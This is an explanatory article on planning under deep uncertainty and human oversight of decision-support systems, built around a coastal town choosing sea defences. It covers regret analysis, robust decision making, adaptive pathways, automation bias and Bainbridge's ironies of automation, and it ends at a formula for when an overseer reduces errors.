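# Human Oversight and Adaptive Decision Support under Deep Uncertainty

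## What deep uncertainty, decision support and human oversight mean

Public bodies and companies use computer models to help make many large decisions, and they usually expect a person to check the models' recommendations. Research on human oversight under deep uncertainty examines how well this works when there are no agreed probabilities for what will happen. It draws on the planning of long-lived infrastructure, such as dikes and railways, and on the psychology of people who supervise machines. These two fields developed mostly separately.

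An imaginary coastal town faces a simple version of the problem when it chooses a sea defence. It can raise its wall by one metre or by two, put a movable barrier across the harbour mouth, or gradually buy out the lowest streets and let the sea cover them. A consultant's model simulates storms, tides and property values to rank the options. The ranking depends on how far the sea will rise by 2100, but the council's expert advisers give different ranges and cannot agree on the odds. The council's officials did not build the model, but they must decide whether to accept its ranking, and they will be held responsible if the town floods.

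### Deep uncertainty

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the US nonprofit research institute RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the main forces in a system affect each other, what probabilities to give the uncertain quantities, or how to value the possible results. The town faces all three. Glaciologists disagree about how ice sheets break up, and nobody can supply odds that the whole council accepts. The hotel owners care about the beach, which a high wall would cut off from the town, while families in the low streets care about keeping their floors dry.

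In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) made an older and narrower distinction between risk and uncertainty. He kept "risk" for cases where people know, by calculation or from past records, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. A fire insurer cannot say which house will burn this year, but it knows roughly how many in ten thousand will, and pooling them removes most of the doubt. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The town is in that position because it has one harbour and one century of warming ahead of it, with no set of similar past cases to count.

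Knight added that if someone could calculate the odds of a one-off event, the ordinary laws of probability would apply to it, so uniqueness alone is not the problem. He also conceded that a person facing a single case will estimate its odds anyway, and will then feel about them as he would about any other odds. This leads to a standing objection to the idea of deep uncertainty, which is that anyone forced to bet will settle on some odds, so planners may as well write down the best ones they can. If climate scientists refuse to, the argument goes, people who know less will supply their own. The objection has force for one person with one set of beliefs, but much less for a council, because a probability that half the members reject cannot settle the vote.

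Deep uncertainty also differs from a lack of data. If the council does not know how strong the old wall is, it can pay someone to drill cores and find out by spring. But it cannot measure how much carbon people will emit in 2060, because that depends on decisions they have not made yet. A longer tide record would not help much either if the ice sheets start to behave in ways the record does not cover. Most real problems involve both. The town may have good statistics on how often storms strike the harbour but no agreed odds on how high the sea will be when they do.

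### Effects that set off other effects

The choice gets harder when a flood defence changes the town it protects. A higher wall makes the low streets look safe, so builders put up more houses there, and a flood that comes over the wall ruins more homes than the model included. This is called feedback, because the action changes the conditions the planner started from. Old flood records become a poorer guide because they describe the town as it was before the wall.

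When effects are delayed, people may not notice a mistake until it is expensive to fix. The new wall might starve a neighbouring beach of sand, and the neighbours might notice only after fifteen years, long after anyone could have moved the wall cheaply. Failures can also spread. If seawater reaches one electricity substation, the pumps stop and rain floods streets that the sea never touched. Such failures make even the insurer's method harder to use, because pooling works best when the insured houses do not all flood on the same night.

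The forecasts for the Channel Tunnel between England and France are an example of missed feedback. Most of the studies left out how ferry operators would change their prices in response and how low-cost airlines would compete. The tunnel opened in 1994, and twenty years later it still carried fewer passengers than forecasters had predicted. More data on past crossings would not have shown how rivals would react to a tunnel that did not yet exist.

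Experts mostly bring their knowledge to policy as predictions. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that under complexity and deep uncertainty, these predictions can often undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. He would rather have experts use several models and work with the people affected to find options that hold up across many futures. His argument is about method and doesn't measure how often prediction fails, but it explains why planners in this field favour adaptive plans, which set first steps, later options, and the conditions for moving from one to the next.

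### What the system does and what the person does

A decision-support system is a model, program or AI system that informs, recommends or prepares a decision. Such systems differ greatly in how much of the work they take over. Most later researchers start from the classification in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides the work into the four functions of gathering information, analysing it, recommending a response, and acting. Suppose the town builds the barrier. Its software may read the tide gauges, use the readings to forecast tonight's peak, recommend closing the gates at nine, and close them. Designers can automate each step fully, partly or not at all.

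Decision aids can differ by fine degrees in how much they leave to the operator. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had people look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule, using one of three versions of an aid for repairing faults. One version gave a diagnosis and left the planning and repair to the operator. Another added a list of the actions to take. The most automated version carried out the whole repair once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan. Manzey and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which the aid went ahead unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. Under that rule, the aid would act even if the operator had left the room, whereas an aid that needed confirmation would wait.

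Human oversight means that people monitor a system and have the knowledge and power to correct, override or stop it. An override is an overseer's decision to depart from what the system recommends. The overseer's role can vary. The duty officer at the barrier might approve each decision, so that no gate moves until she presses a button. She might instead watch the software close the gates by itself, with the power to stop it. Or the council might set the rules in advance (close above a certain forecast height, never close on a ship in the channel) and have nobody watch the individual closures.

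*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, treats real-time oversight as the kind that can matter most because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. This reasoning is convincing for a benefit claim or a gate closure. It is less convincing for the sea wall, where much of the oversight that matters takes place earlier, when officials decide which futures the model will run and how much flooding they would accept.

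The number of decisions limits which role is practical. A welfare office that handles thousands of cases a day can rarely have someone approve each one, so it may have staff review a sample instead. The EDPS points out that reviewers see the sampled decisions only after they have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may live with errors nobody finds.

A person's job title may not match the role they perform. The EDPS considers a decision effectively automated if an official accepts a recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, even if a human signs the decision. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to assume that the system is making the decisions and to arrange oversight accordingly. A separate question is whether the overseer has the knowledge, power, time and motivation to do the job.

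### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less, usually after it has worked well. Automation bias is following a system's output, or failing to act because it gave no warning, despite available evidence that it is wrong. Suppose the barrier software has forecast the tide correctly for two years, and the duty officer, who used to compare every forecast with the gauge on the pier, now hardly looks at the gauge. She is complacent even on evenings when the forecast is right. If she then sees the gauge reading far above a forecast low tide, but leaves the gates open because no alarm has sounded, she is showing automation bias.

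Her mistake was an error of omission. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes in full the definition by Mosier and colleagues, which also covers errors of commission, where a person wrongly follows the machine's advice. The officer would commit one if she shut the gates on the software's instruction while the gauge showed a calm sea.

Researchers distinguish automation bias from complacency in different ways. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, classify cases by what the machine did, so that incorrect advice triggers automation bias and missing advice brings out complacency. By their definition, the officer who waited for an alarm was complacent. Manzey and colleagues look at what the person did. Someone who follows bad advice may have seen the contrary evidence and followed the machine anyway,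 or may never have looked, which they regard as much the same as complacency. Their results suggested that people may also look at the contrary evidence without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that the two overlap, with attention central to each. The distinction is still useful because an officer who never looks at the gauge needs a reason to look, whereas one who looks and defers may need more confidence, or more authority, to disagree.

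Complacency is also hard to judge because it depends on how often a person ought to check. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a scale for measuring people's tendency towards complacency, most definitions share the same elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some norm requires, and performance suffers. If the software errs once in ten thousand tides, an officer who verifies every forecast spends nearly all that effort for nothing. It would be unfair to call her complacent for checking less until someone has worked out what the norm should be. Under deep uncertainty nobody can work that out with confidence, because the answer depends on how often the software will err in conditions it has never encountered.

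Hospitals already face this. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable system may assess a patient unlike those in its training data and confidently report a low risk of cancer, after which a busy clinician stops considering alternatives. Language models may add to the problem. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that their fluent, coherent recommendations make readers less inclined to work out a different interpretation and can hide how uncertain the answers are.

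### Four kinds of responsibility

If the gates stay open and the low streets flood, people will ask who was responsible, and they may mean different things by "responsible".

Causal responsibility is the share of an outcome that a person's own choices determined. If the alarm reached the duty officer two minutes before the surge and the gates take twenty minutes to close, her share was close to zero. Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a post. Watching the barrier that night was the officer's job, whether or not anything happened. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise. A technician who knew that the gauge was faulty and kept quiet to avoid paperwork deserves blame, even if he was at home when the water came. Legal responsibility is whatever the law makes someone answer for. In some countries, the council might owe the householders compensation even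 if none of its staff did anything wrong.

Confusing role responsibility with causal responsibility does practical harm. Because the officer had the job of stopping the flood, people assume she could have stopped it. The EDPS observes that blame after a failure often lands on the individual at the controls. It gives the example of aviation, where the label "pilot error" can hide poor training, flawed procedures, badly designed displays and pressure from the employer.

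### Slow decisions and fast ones

Choosing the defence and operating it are different tasks. The town chooses once, lives with the choice for decades and cannot easily reverse it. If it picks the barrier, an officer and a program will decide, perhaps several nights each winter, whether to shut the gates in the next few hours. Other fast decisions take seconds, as when a driver takes the wheel from an automated car, or days, as when a caseworker reviews a benefit claim.

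Fast decisions recur, so they form the groups of instances that Knight found missing in unique situations. After enough winters the town can count false alarms and missed surges. Experimenters can also repeat fast decisions in a laboratory. In the capsule simulation of Manzey and colleagues, a repair took sixty seconds, so one volunteer could work through many faults. Nobody can run an experiment that compares sea walls in a hundred towns over a century of rising seas. For this reason most of the evidence on oversight comes from fast decisions, while most of the theory of planning under deep uncertainty was written for slow ones.

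It is unclear how far evidence from fast experiments applies to slow decisions. Officials choosing a wall have months to commission a second model or consult a critic, and the officer at the gates does not, so the experiments may make oversight of slow decisions look worse than it is. But the officer learns by morning whether her override was right, while an official who overrules the model on the height of the wall may retire before anyone knows. Knight noted that people's confidence in their judgements is largely independent of how good those judgements are. Slow decisions give people few chances to correct that confidence through experience.

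Complacency may also arise in a one-off decision, because a good record elsewhere can take the place of a long run of successes. In October 2008 Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told a congressional committee that he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works. He said he was shocked because he had seen considerable evidence for forty years or more that the model worked exceptionally well. His model was a set of beliefs about markets, not a piece of software, and one man's testimony cannot establish a pattern. But it is at least a hint that decades of success can discourage checking, as an afternoon of success can.

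Different kinds of evidence help answer different questions about human oversight. Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions, for instance that an overseer with no time to act plays no causal role in the result, but it cannot show how often real overseers are in that position. Experiments are the best way to find causes, because the experimenter can give some people an aid, withhold it from others and make it fail on purpose. But experiments are removed from the real job. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, for example, the participants were 56 engineering students who had never used the simulation before. Field observation shows what trained people do under real stakes and workloads, though it seldom reveals what they would have done without the system. Case reports, such as accident inquiries and court judgments, can trace one failure through software, staff and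 management in more detail than any experiment. But investigators usually open a case because something went wrong, so case reports cannot show how many disasters attentive overseers prevented.

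## Planning methods for futures without agreed probabilities

A conventional analysis of the town's sea defences would start with agreed odds for each rate of sea-level rise and then find the defence with the lowest average cost. The town has no agreed odds. Planning methods for deep uncertainty start instead with a plan the council is already considering. Analysts run the plan through many possible futures and look for the ones in which it fails. The council then needs to argue about odds only where they would change its choice.

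RAND and its Dutch partners set out five of these methods in their book. Two of them, Robust Decision Making (RDM) and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP), dominate the guidance for practitioners. *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Schlumberger, Gold et al., 2026) collected 28 guides, games and other resources, of which 19 covered DAPP and nine covered RDM. Info-gap theory, another of the five, has a different starting point, which its critics dispute.

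### Framing the problem and simulating futures

RDM grew out of an argument at RAND about combat simulations. In 1982, as a British task force began its two-month voyage to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to give insight. The sceptics asked what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions. RDM is one answer to that question. Analysts can use a model that is too weak to predict the future to test how a plan would fare under a given set of assumptions, and a computer can repeat the test for thousands of sets.

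Councillors, residents and analysts first discuss and list the results they care about, the actions they could take, the uncertainties outside their control, and the relationships that connect all of these. Analysts later write the relationships into a simulation model, and no run of it will include anything the group left off the list. If nobody mentions that a dike may attract builders, every simulated flood will hit only the houses that exist today. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) explores using generative AI to help with this stage. It reviews the main methods and concludes that they specify which components a group must produce but give little guidance on how to produce them efficiently.

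Analysts then set a range for each uncertain quantity, and the computer draws combinations of values from those ranges. Each combination is one future, and the computer runs every plan in every future. An early application of RDM compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology, using a model with thirty uncertain inputs. The analysts required each future to reproduce economic growth and the market shares of different energy technologies from 1950 to 2000, and they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 futures that were as different from each other as possible. Even though all of these futures matched the historical data, their emissions for the middle of this century differed by as much as a factor of ten.

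People have to decide which futures count as plausible. In the carbon study, the analysts let no technology spread faster than the fastest spread on record. This excluded wild futures, but also any real break with the past. Setting a range is already a judgement about probability, because it gives everything outside the range a probability of zero. It is a weaker judgement than a full set of odds, and a divided council may find it easier to accept.

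Analysts also cannot infer probabilities from the results, because they chose how many runs to give each kind of future. If a dike fails in a fifth of the runs, that does not mean it has a one-in-five chance of failing.

### Regret and the three dikes

Suppose the council has narrowed its choice to a low dike, a high dike, and a low dike on a broad base that it will raise if the sea reaches a set trigger level. This example uses three futures to show the arithmetic, though a real analysis would use hundreds or thousands. The invented costs below, in € million, cover construction and flood damage over the life of the dike. Regrets are in brackets.

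| Plan | Slow rise | Moderate rise | Fast rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dike | 40 (0) | 90 (5) | 200 (90) | 90 |
| High dike | 100 (60) | 100 (15) | 110 (0) | 60 |
| Low dike, raised on a trigger | 50 (10) | 85 (0) | 130 (20) | 20 |

Regret is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. If the sea rises fast, the high dike is the cheapest at 110, so the low dike, at 200, has a regret of 90. If the sea rises slowly, the low dike is the cheapest at 40, so the high dike, at 100, has a regret of 60.

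The table requires no probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, and by that rule the council would build the dike it can raise later. For each sea-level outcome in the table, this adaptive plan costs at most €20 million more than the best option for that outcome.

Two advisers can calculate expected costs correctly and still recommend different plans because they assign different probabilities to the same futures. One adviser gives the slow, moderate and fast futures probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Her expected costs are 55.5 for the low dike, 59.25 for the adaptive plan and 100.5 for the high dike, so she recommends the low dike. Her colleague uses probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, gets expected costs of 124, 96 and 104 for the same options, and recommends the adaptive plan.

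Analysts using RDM would respond to this disagreement by finding the probability at which the recommendation changes. If the moderate future keeps its 15% probability, the low dike has the lower expected cost only while the chance of a fast rise is below about 10%. Councillors therefore don't need to settle whether that chance is 2% or 6%, but if they disagree over whether it is 5% or 40%, the answer affects the recommendation and they can look for evidence about it.

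People also choose the rule for comparing plans, and that choice can determine which plan is selected. A council that wants the lowest worst-case cost would build the high dike, which never costs more than 110. It would do the same if it wanted costs to stay under 120 in as many futures as possible, since the high dike does so in all three and each of the other plans in only two. But if it wanted regret to stay under 25 in as many futures as possible, it would choose the adaptive plan. RDM analysts commonly count futures this way because a rule based on the largest regret makes the choice depend on one extreme case. *A structured framework for context-based selection of DMDU approaches* (Hashemi Madani, Horne and John, 2025) offers water managers a way to choose an approach according to the context, but the council must still decide whether avoiding wasted money matters more to it than avoiding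 flooding.

Regret also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose a fourth plan would cost only 60 if the sea rises fast but far too much otherwise. Adding it would raise the adaptive plan's largest regret to 70 and leave the high dike's at 60, so the council would switch to the high dike, although neither of those plans had changed. An official could therefore steer the choice by adding an option that no one would choose, which is a good reason to let outsiders see and question the list.

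### Finding where a plan fails

A database of several thousand runs is harder to read than a table with three futures, so analysts use scenario discovery to turn it into something a council can discuss. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), which applies the method to reducing stress among people in Copenhagen, describes it as identifying the combinations of model inputs for which a proposed policy does worse than the alternatives. In practice, analysts often set an absolute standard instead and look for the futures in which the plan fails to meet it.

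Suppose a computer has tested the low dike in 1,000 futures, and flood damage exceeds what the council will accept in 200 of them. An algorithm then searches for a short rule that separates these failures from the rest. A common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a box that contains every future and repeatedly trims thin slices off its sides so that failures make up a larger share of what remains. The resulting rule might pick out futures in which the sea rises by more than 70 centimetres and builders put up more than 500 homes behind the dike.

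Analysts judge such a rule mainly by two measures. Coverage is the share of all failures that fit the rule. Density is the share of futures fitting the rule that are failures. If 180 futures fit the rule and the dike fails in 150 of them, coverage is 150 out of 200, or 75%, and density is 150 out of 180, or 83%. Raising one measure usually lowers the other. A looser rule, such as any rise above 50 centimetres, might include 190 of the failures but also 210 futures in which the dike holds, which would raise coverage to 95% and lower density to less than half.

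The computer can list the rules along this trade-off, but people have to pick one. They might want high coverage if a missed failure could kill people, and high density if they will spend money whenever the conditions in the rule appear. They must also decide how complicated the rule can be, since one with seven conditions may fit the runs very well but be too complicated for a council to use. People set the standard that defines failure too, and the algorithm might return a different rule if the council accepted slightly more damage.

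The rule in the example also helps the council act, because it is based on two quantities the council can monitor or even influence, the height of the sea and the number of new homes. The council could limit building behind the dike, or write both quantities into the plan as signposts. Analysts then revise the plan and run the new version through the futures again.

The carbon study shows how a revision and a recheck can work. Across its 1,611 futures, taxes alone and taxes combined with subsidies consistently did better than subsidies alone or doing nothing. Taxes alone did best where clean technologies spread easily and climate damage was small, and the combination did best elsewhere. The combination had fairly low regret in the futures where taxes alone did better, while taxes alone had fairly high regret in the rest. Both policies were adaptive. For example, the subsidy would end once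 the technology reached a set share of the market, or if it failed to reach a minimum share after a set number of years.

The analysts had based that comparison on only six of the thirty uncertain inputs, so they had an algorithm search the other 24 for a future that would contradict their conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This is a stronger check than rereading one's own assumptions, but it could not find counterexamples that depended on effects missing from the model.

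### Tipping points and the pathways map

RDM can produce any kind of plan, although its users often end with an adaptive one. DAPP plans are adaptive from the start. Planners who use DAPP expect every defence to become inadequate eventually, and they work out in advance what could follow. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two older approaches, one for monitoring a plan and preparing corrections, the other for sequencing possible actions.

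The method depends on the adaptation tipping point, which is the condition under which an action no longer meets the plan's objectives. Suppose the low dike stops meeting the town's safety standard once the sea has risen by 60 centimetres. That is its tipping point whether the rise takes fifty years or a hundred and fifty. Climate scenarios affect only the date when the dike reaches that point, which Haasnoot and colleagues call the action's sell-by date. The idea came from a practical problem in the Netherlands, where officials had to update every strategic plan based on the old national climate scenarios when new ones came out in 2006. If a plan records how much change each action can withstand, officials can replace the scenarios and keep the rest of the plan.

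To find tipping points, the computer simulates each action under conditions that change over time and records when the action first misses its target. Haasnoot and colleagues say the date only needs to be roughly right, for example fifty years on average, forty at the earliest and sixty at the latest. People must set the target, and their choice can move the tipping point a long way. In a worked example on a fictional river, the planners' target is at most about seven days a year when boats cannot sail. The average over the previous 25 years was 29, so the existing policy has already failed by that standard. It would still be adequate if the target were thirty days.

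Planners then draw the actions on a diagram like a metro map. The horizontal axis shows time or the amount of sea-level rise, and each action is a coloured line. A line ends at a terminal where the action reaches its tipping point, and transfer stations show which other actions planners could switch to. Every complete route meets the objectives, but routes differ in cost and side effects, which planners list on a separate scorecard.

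In the sample map of Haasnoot and colleagues, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and four actions could replace it. Two last for the whole century in every scenario. Another lasts only about five years before planners need to switch again. The fourth lasts the century in every scenario except one, so choosing it is a gamble that this scenario will not happen. The map contains nine routes in all. Planners could not have compared these routes by ranking the four actions individually, because an action that looks cheap at first may lead to an expensive switch.

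A map for the town might show one route from the low dike to a raised dike and then to a barrier across the harbour mouth, and another from the low dike to buying out the lowest streets. If the council allows houses right up against the dike, there will be no room to widen its base, and the first route will no longer be possible. The plan's first steps would therefore include keeping that strip empty, which costs something now and may prove unnecessary. Software can draw the map once it has the tipping points, but people must decide which switches are realistic, including whether a later council would ever be willing to demolish a street. In practice, planners often sketch the whole map from expert judgement before they build a detailed model.

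Haasnoot and colleagues applied the method on paper to water management in the Rhine delta and concluded that it deserved further testing and use. They did not claim to have shown that plans made this way turn out better. London and the Netherlands have since adopted adaptive flood plans.

### Setting a trigger

The last part of a pathways plan is monitoring. A signpost is a quantity that people watch to see whether the plan's assumptions still hold, and a trigger is the value of the signpost at which they must decide on or begin a change of plan. Besides moving to the next pathway on the map, planners may respond to a trigger by adjusting the existing action, taking up an opportunity, or reassessing the entire plan if its assumptions no longer hold.

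In the dike example, the adaptive plan's advantage depends on monitoring and timely action. Suppose the tide gauge breaks, or the council sees the readings but puts off the decision, and a fast rise arrives before anyone has raised the dike. The adaptive plan then costs 190, nearly as much as the low dike. Its largest regret rises from 20 to 80, so the high dike, with a largest regret of 60, becomes the best choice on that measure. Under the second adviser's probabilities, the adaptive plan has a lower expected cost than the high dike only if the chance of missing the trigger in a fast rise is below one in three. A council that chooses the adaptive plan is therefore trusting its successors to watch a gauge for decades and then spend a lot of money based on its readings.

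A trigger has to come early enough for people to finish the work. Suppose raising the dike takes twelve years from the council's decision, and the sea could rise by as much as 15 millimetres a year. The sea could then rise by 18 centimetres during the works, so with a tipping point at 60 centimetres the council must decide at 42 centimetres. But if the sea goes on to rise by only 4 millimetres a year, the old dike would have lasted another 45 years, and the council will have finished 33 years early. Setting the trigger higher would avoid that waste but would risk a flood if the sea rises fast.

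The council can ease this conflict by splitting the decision. At a lower warning value, it could pay for the design, permits and land, which cost far less than construction. If construction then takes five years, its trigger can rise to 52.5 centimetres. In the slow case, the council would finish about 14 years early instead of 33.

Choosing what to measure is also hard. Average sea level rises and falls over several years with El Niño and similar cycles, which can hide or exaggerate the trend. People care about destructive floods, but these are so rare that a decade without one proves little, and two bad storms in a row may be chance. In 2018, researchers studying New Zealand's coast proposed counting smaller events, which happen often enough to reveal a change.

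Their method uses three water levels. At today's sea level, a storm tide has an 18% chance each year of reaching the lowest, a 5% chance of reaching the middle one and a 1% chance of reaching the highest. An early warning comes when storm tides reach the lowest level five times in ten years, and the trigger comes when they reach the middle level that often. The researchers set the harmful threshold at the same frequency for the highest level, when a flood that used to come about once a century would come every other year on average.

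Requiring five events makes the council less likely to act on a run of bad luck. If the sea were not rising and years were independent, the chance of five or more such years in a given ten would be about 2% at the lowest level and about 1 in 16,000 at the middle one. A council that reached the trigger could therefore be fairly sure that something had changed.

The computer combined projections of sea-level rise with the record of storm tides at six New Zealand sites and calculated when each count was likely to occur. The median ten-year periods began in 2030 for the warning, 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the harmful threshold. The eleven years between the trigger and the threshold would be one year too few for the twelve-year dike works. The periods also overlapped once the researchers allowed for uncertainty. They had 80% confidence that the warning would come before the threshold but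 only 50% confidence that the trigger would.

A cautious council could move its trigger earlier, and the researchers thought planners could design one they were confident would come in time. But such a trigger might come decades before the threshold, and the researchers found no way to avoid this using water levels alone. They suggested adding other kinds of signpost, such as insurers withdrawing cover or residents finding the disruption intolerable. These would show what people could still cope with, though an insurer might also leave for reasons unrelated to the sea.

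The New Zealand numbers did not apply to every coast. In Zanzibar and at Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, tides dominate and extreme water levels are only slightly higher than common ones, so a small rise in sea level takes the water past all three levels in quick succession. The warning conditions were already occurring there. At Cuxhaven in Germany and Galveston in Texas, storm surges push rare floods far above ordinary high water, and the New Zealand threshold was unlikely to occur before 2200. That date would falsely reassure people in Galveston, because a single hurricane could flood them much sooner, so the researchers set a lower threshold for such places. Their calculations also assumed that storms would keep their past pattern, and every date will come earlier if storms become more frequent.

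### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a single best estimate, whereas the methods described so far consider a wide range of futures and favor none. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* lists three things that users of info-gap theory must supply: a model of the system, a performance requirement, and a model of the uncertainty. The uncertainty model describes a set of futures around the estimate. The computer widens this set step by step until it contains a future in which the plan misses the requirement. The plan's robustness is how far the set can widen before that happens, and planners prefer the plan that can tolerate the largest error in the estimate.

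Critics object that this method only searches around one estimate, which under deep uncertainty may be badly wrong. The two fixed dikes show why the choice of estimate matters. Suppose the sea rises by 30, 60 and 120 centimetres in the slow, moderate and fast futures, costs change linearly between them, and the council accepts a regret of at most €30 million. The low dike then exceeds that limit if the sea rises by more than about 83 centimetres, and the high dike exceeds it, because of wasted money, if the sea rises by less than 48. With an estimate of 60 centimetres, the low dike stays within the limit for errors of up to 23 centimetres and the high dike for errors of up to 12, so the low dike is more robust. With an estimate of 70, the figures are 13 and 22, so the high dike is more robust. The town's experts disagree by well over the 10 centimetres that separate these estimates.

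Defenders of the theory reply that the search has no fixed boundary. The set grows until the plan fails, so a plan that tolerates large errors gets credit for futures far from the estimate. They add that planners usually know something, and that it would be odd to discard the best estimate because it is uncertain. The first reply answers the charge that the method ignores distant futures altogether. It does not resolve the reversal, because the search stops at the nearest failure and performance beyond that point does not affect a plan's score. Planners can repeat the calculation from several estimates to see whether the ranking holds. In the example, the dike that the council can raise passes this check, since its regret never exceeds 20 in the range.

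### Interacting conditions and the size of the computation

Each of these examples has one main uncertainty, the height of the sea. The town has several, and they affect each other. For example, a higher dike can attract builders, and a flooded substation can stop the pumps. *Evaluating deep uncertainty tools for complex decision problems* (November 2025) reports that nobody had systematically assessed whether the planning methods suit such problems. It defines them as problems in which several uncertain conditions interact and decision-makers must judge how interventions perform across those conditions, including synergies, trade-offs and unintended consequences. The paper proposes two structural criteria and uses a simplified case to check a representative set of methods against them. It then adds the complexity of the problem to an existing classification of the methods, so that planners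 can consider it when they choose or adapt one.

A test like this can show whether a method has a place for an interaction, but not whether planners who use the method make better decisions, which would take experiments with people. In the town's case, a pathways map whose only axis is sea-level rise cannot show that raising the dike will bring forward the date when the town needs stronger pumps. Some planners have started to extend DAPP, and *Decision-making in our uncertain world* (Curran, Wreford and Logan, 2023), a guide for New Zealand practitioners, lists a multi-risk version alongside the original. RDM has no such limit in principle, because analysts can add any interaction they understand to the simulation, although doing so increases computing time.

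Schlumberger and colleagues found that the amount of computing required remains a serious problem. They identified 16 software tools by surveying a professional mailing list with more than 1,400 members and adding their own suggestions. None of the tools requires advanced programming skills, and three support every part of an analysis, from generating futures to finding where plans fail. But RDM and related methods can require hundreds of thousands or millions of model runs, and the leading tools rely on Python, a comparatively slow programming language. Some of these can spread the work over many processors, but the reviewers judged that they may still be unsuitable for the largest studies. None of the 16 had built-in support for the file formats that handle very large volumes of results efficiently. The reviewers acknowledge that their list may reflect the tools their contributors happened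 to know, so they may have missed a better one.

The number of possible plans can grow even faster than the number of futures. For example, a plan with twelve settings, each of which can take ten values, has a trillion possible combinations. Analysts therefore use search algorithms that try a small fraction of the combinations and keep the best ones they find.

Computing power is only one reason why officials have been slow to take up these methods. Schlumberger and colleagues also blame scattered guidance. *Decision making under deep uncertainties* (Bonjean Stanton and Roelich, 2021) reviewed how applicable the methods are in practice and drew attention to the institutions, organisations and individuals involved. Many public bodies cannot afford to have the simulation model built.

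Suppose one run of a detailed model of the town, including housing, pumps and power lines, takes ten minutes. Running 300,000 cases would take one processor more than five and a half years, or a thousand processors about two days. A consultant without a thousand processors will simplify the model until it runs in seconds. The quickest way to do that is to remove the links between housing, pumps and power. The council may then receive a plan that passed 300,000 tests but was never tested against a failure that spreads from the substation to the pumps.

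## When a human overseer makes a decision system better or worse

An engineer who knew the town might have noticed that the council's model left out the link between the substation and the pumps, and people expect overseers to catch gaps like this. But an overseer can also reject a correct recommendation. Human oversight helps only if overseers catch errors more often than they reject correct recommendations, and there are several reasons why they may not.

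### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial plant can add to the problems designers have with its human operators. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible, then leaves them the tasks he cannot work out how to automate. The operators end up with an arbitrary set of duties, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

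Monitoring a machine does not maintain the skills needed to take over from it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has monitored a machine for years may control it like a beginner when it fails. She then has to work out whether the readings are swinging because of the fault or because of her own corrections. She also needs more skill than in normal operation, because something has already gone wrong.

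Knowledge also fades. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Researchers have since tried to measure such losses in hospitals. Manual operators might also come in up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for the state of the plant. A duty officer woken by an alarm at two in the morning has to decide without that preparation.

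Monitoring is also hard because even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice if an alarm fails. A traditional remedy is to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that designers install the computer because it decides better than the operator, then give the operator what she called the impossible task of checking its decisions. The operator cannot repeat the computer's calculations in time, and so can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make these decisions, it is unclear why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

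She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training has to teach general strategies. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because they rarely need anyone to step in. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her idea to training, procedures and design, which can also enlarge the problems they are supposed to solve.

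Bainbridge argued from earlier studies in a short paper and did not measure how often these problems cause failures. Her reasoning also applies to slow decisions, perhaps with more force, because an official may choose a sea defence only once in a career and so have no earlier practice to draw on.

### When oversight reduces errors

Suppose that at each high tide the barrier software recommends either closing the gates or leaving them open, and that it is wrong in a share p of cases. The duty officer overrides a share d of its wrong recommendations and a share f of its right ones. Because there are only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision, and overriding a right one always produces an error. On average she removes d × p errors per case and adds f × (1 − p). Her oversight therefore reduces errors only if

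d × p > f × (1 − p)

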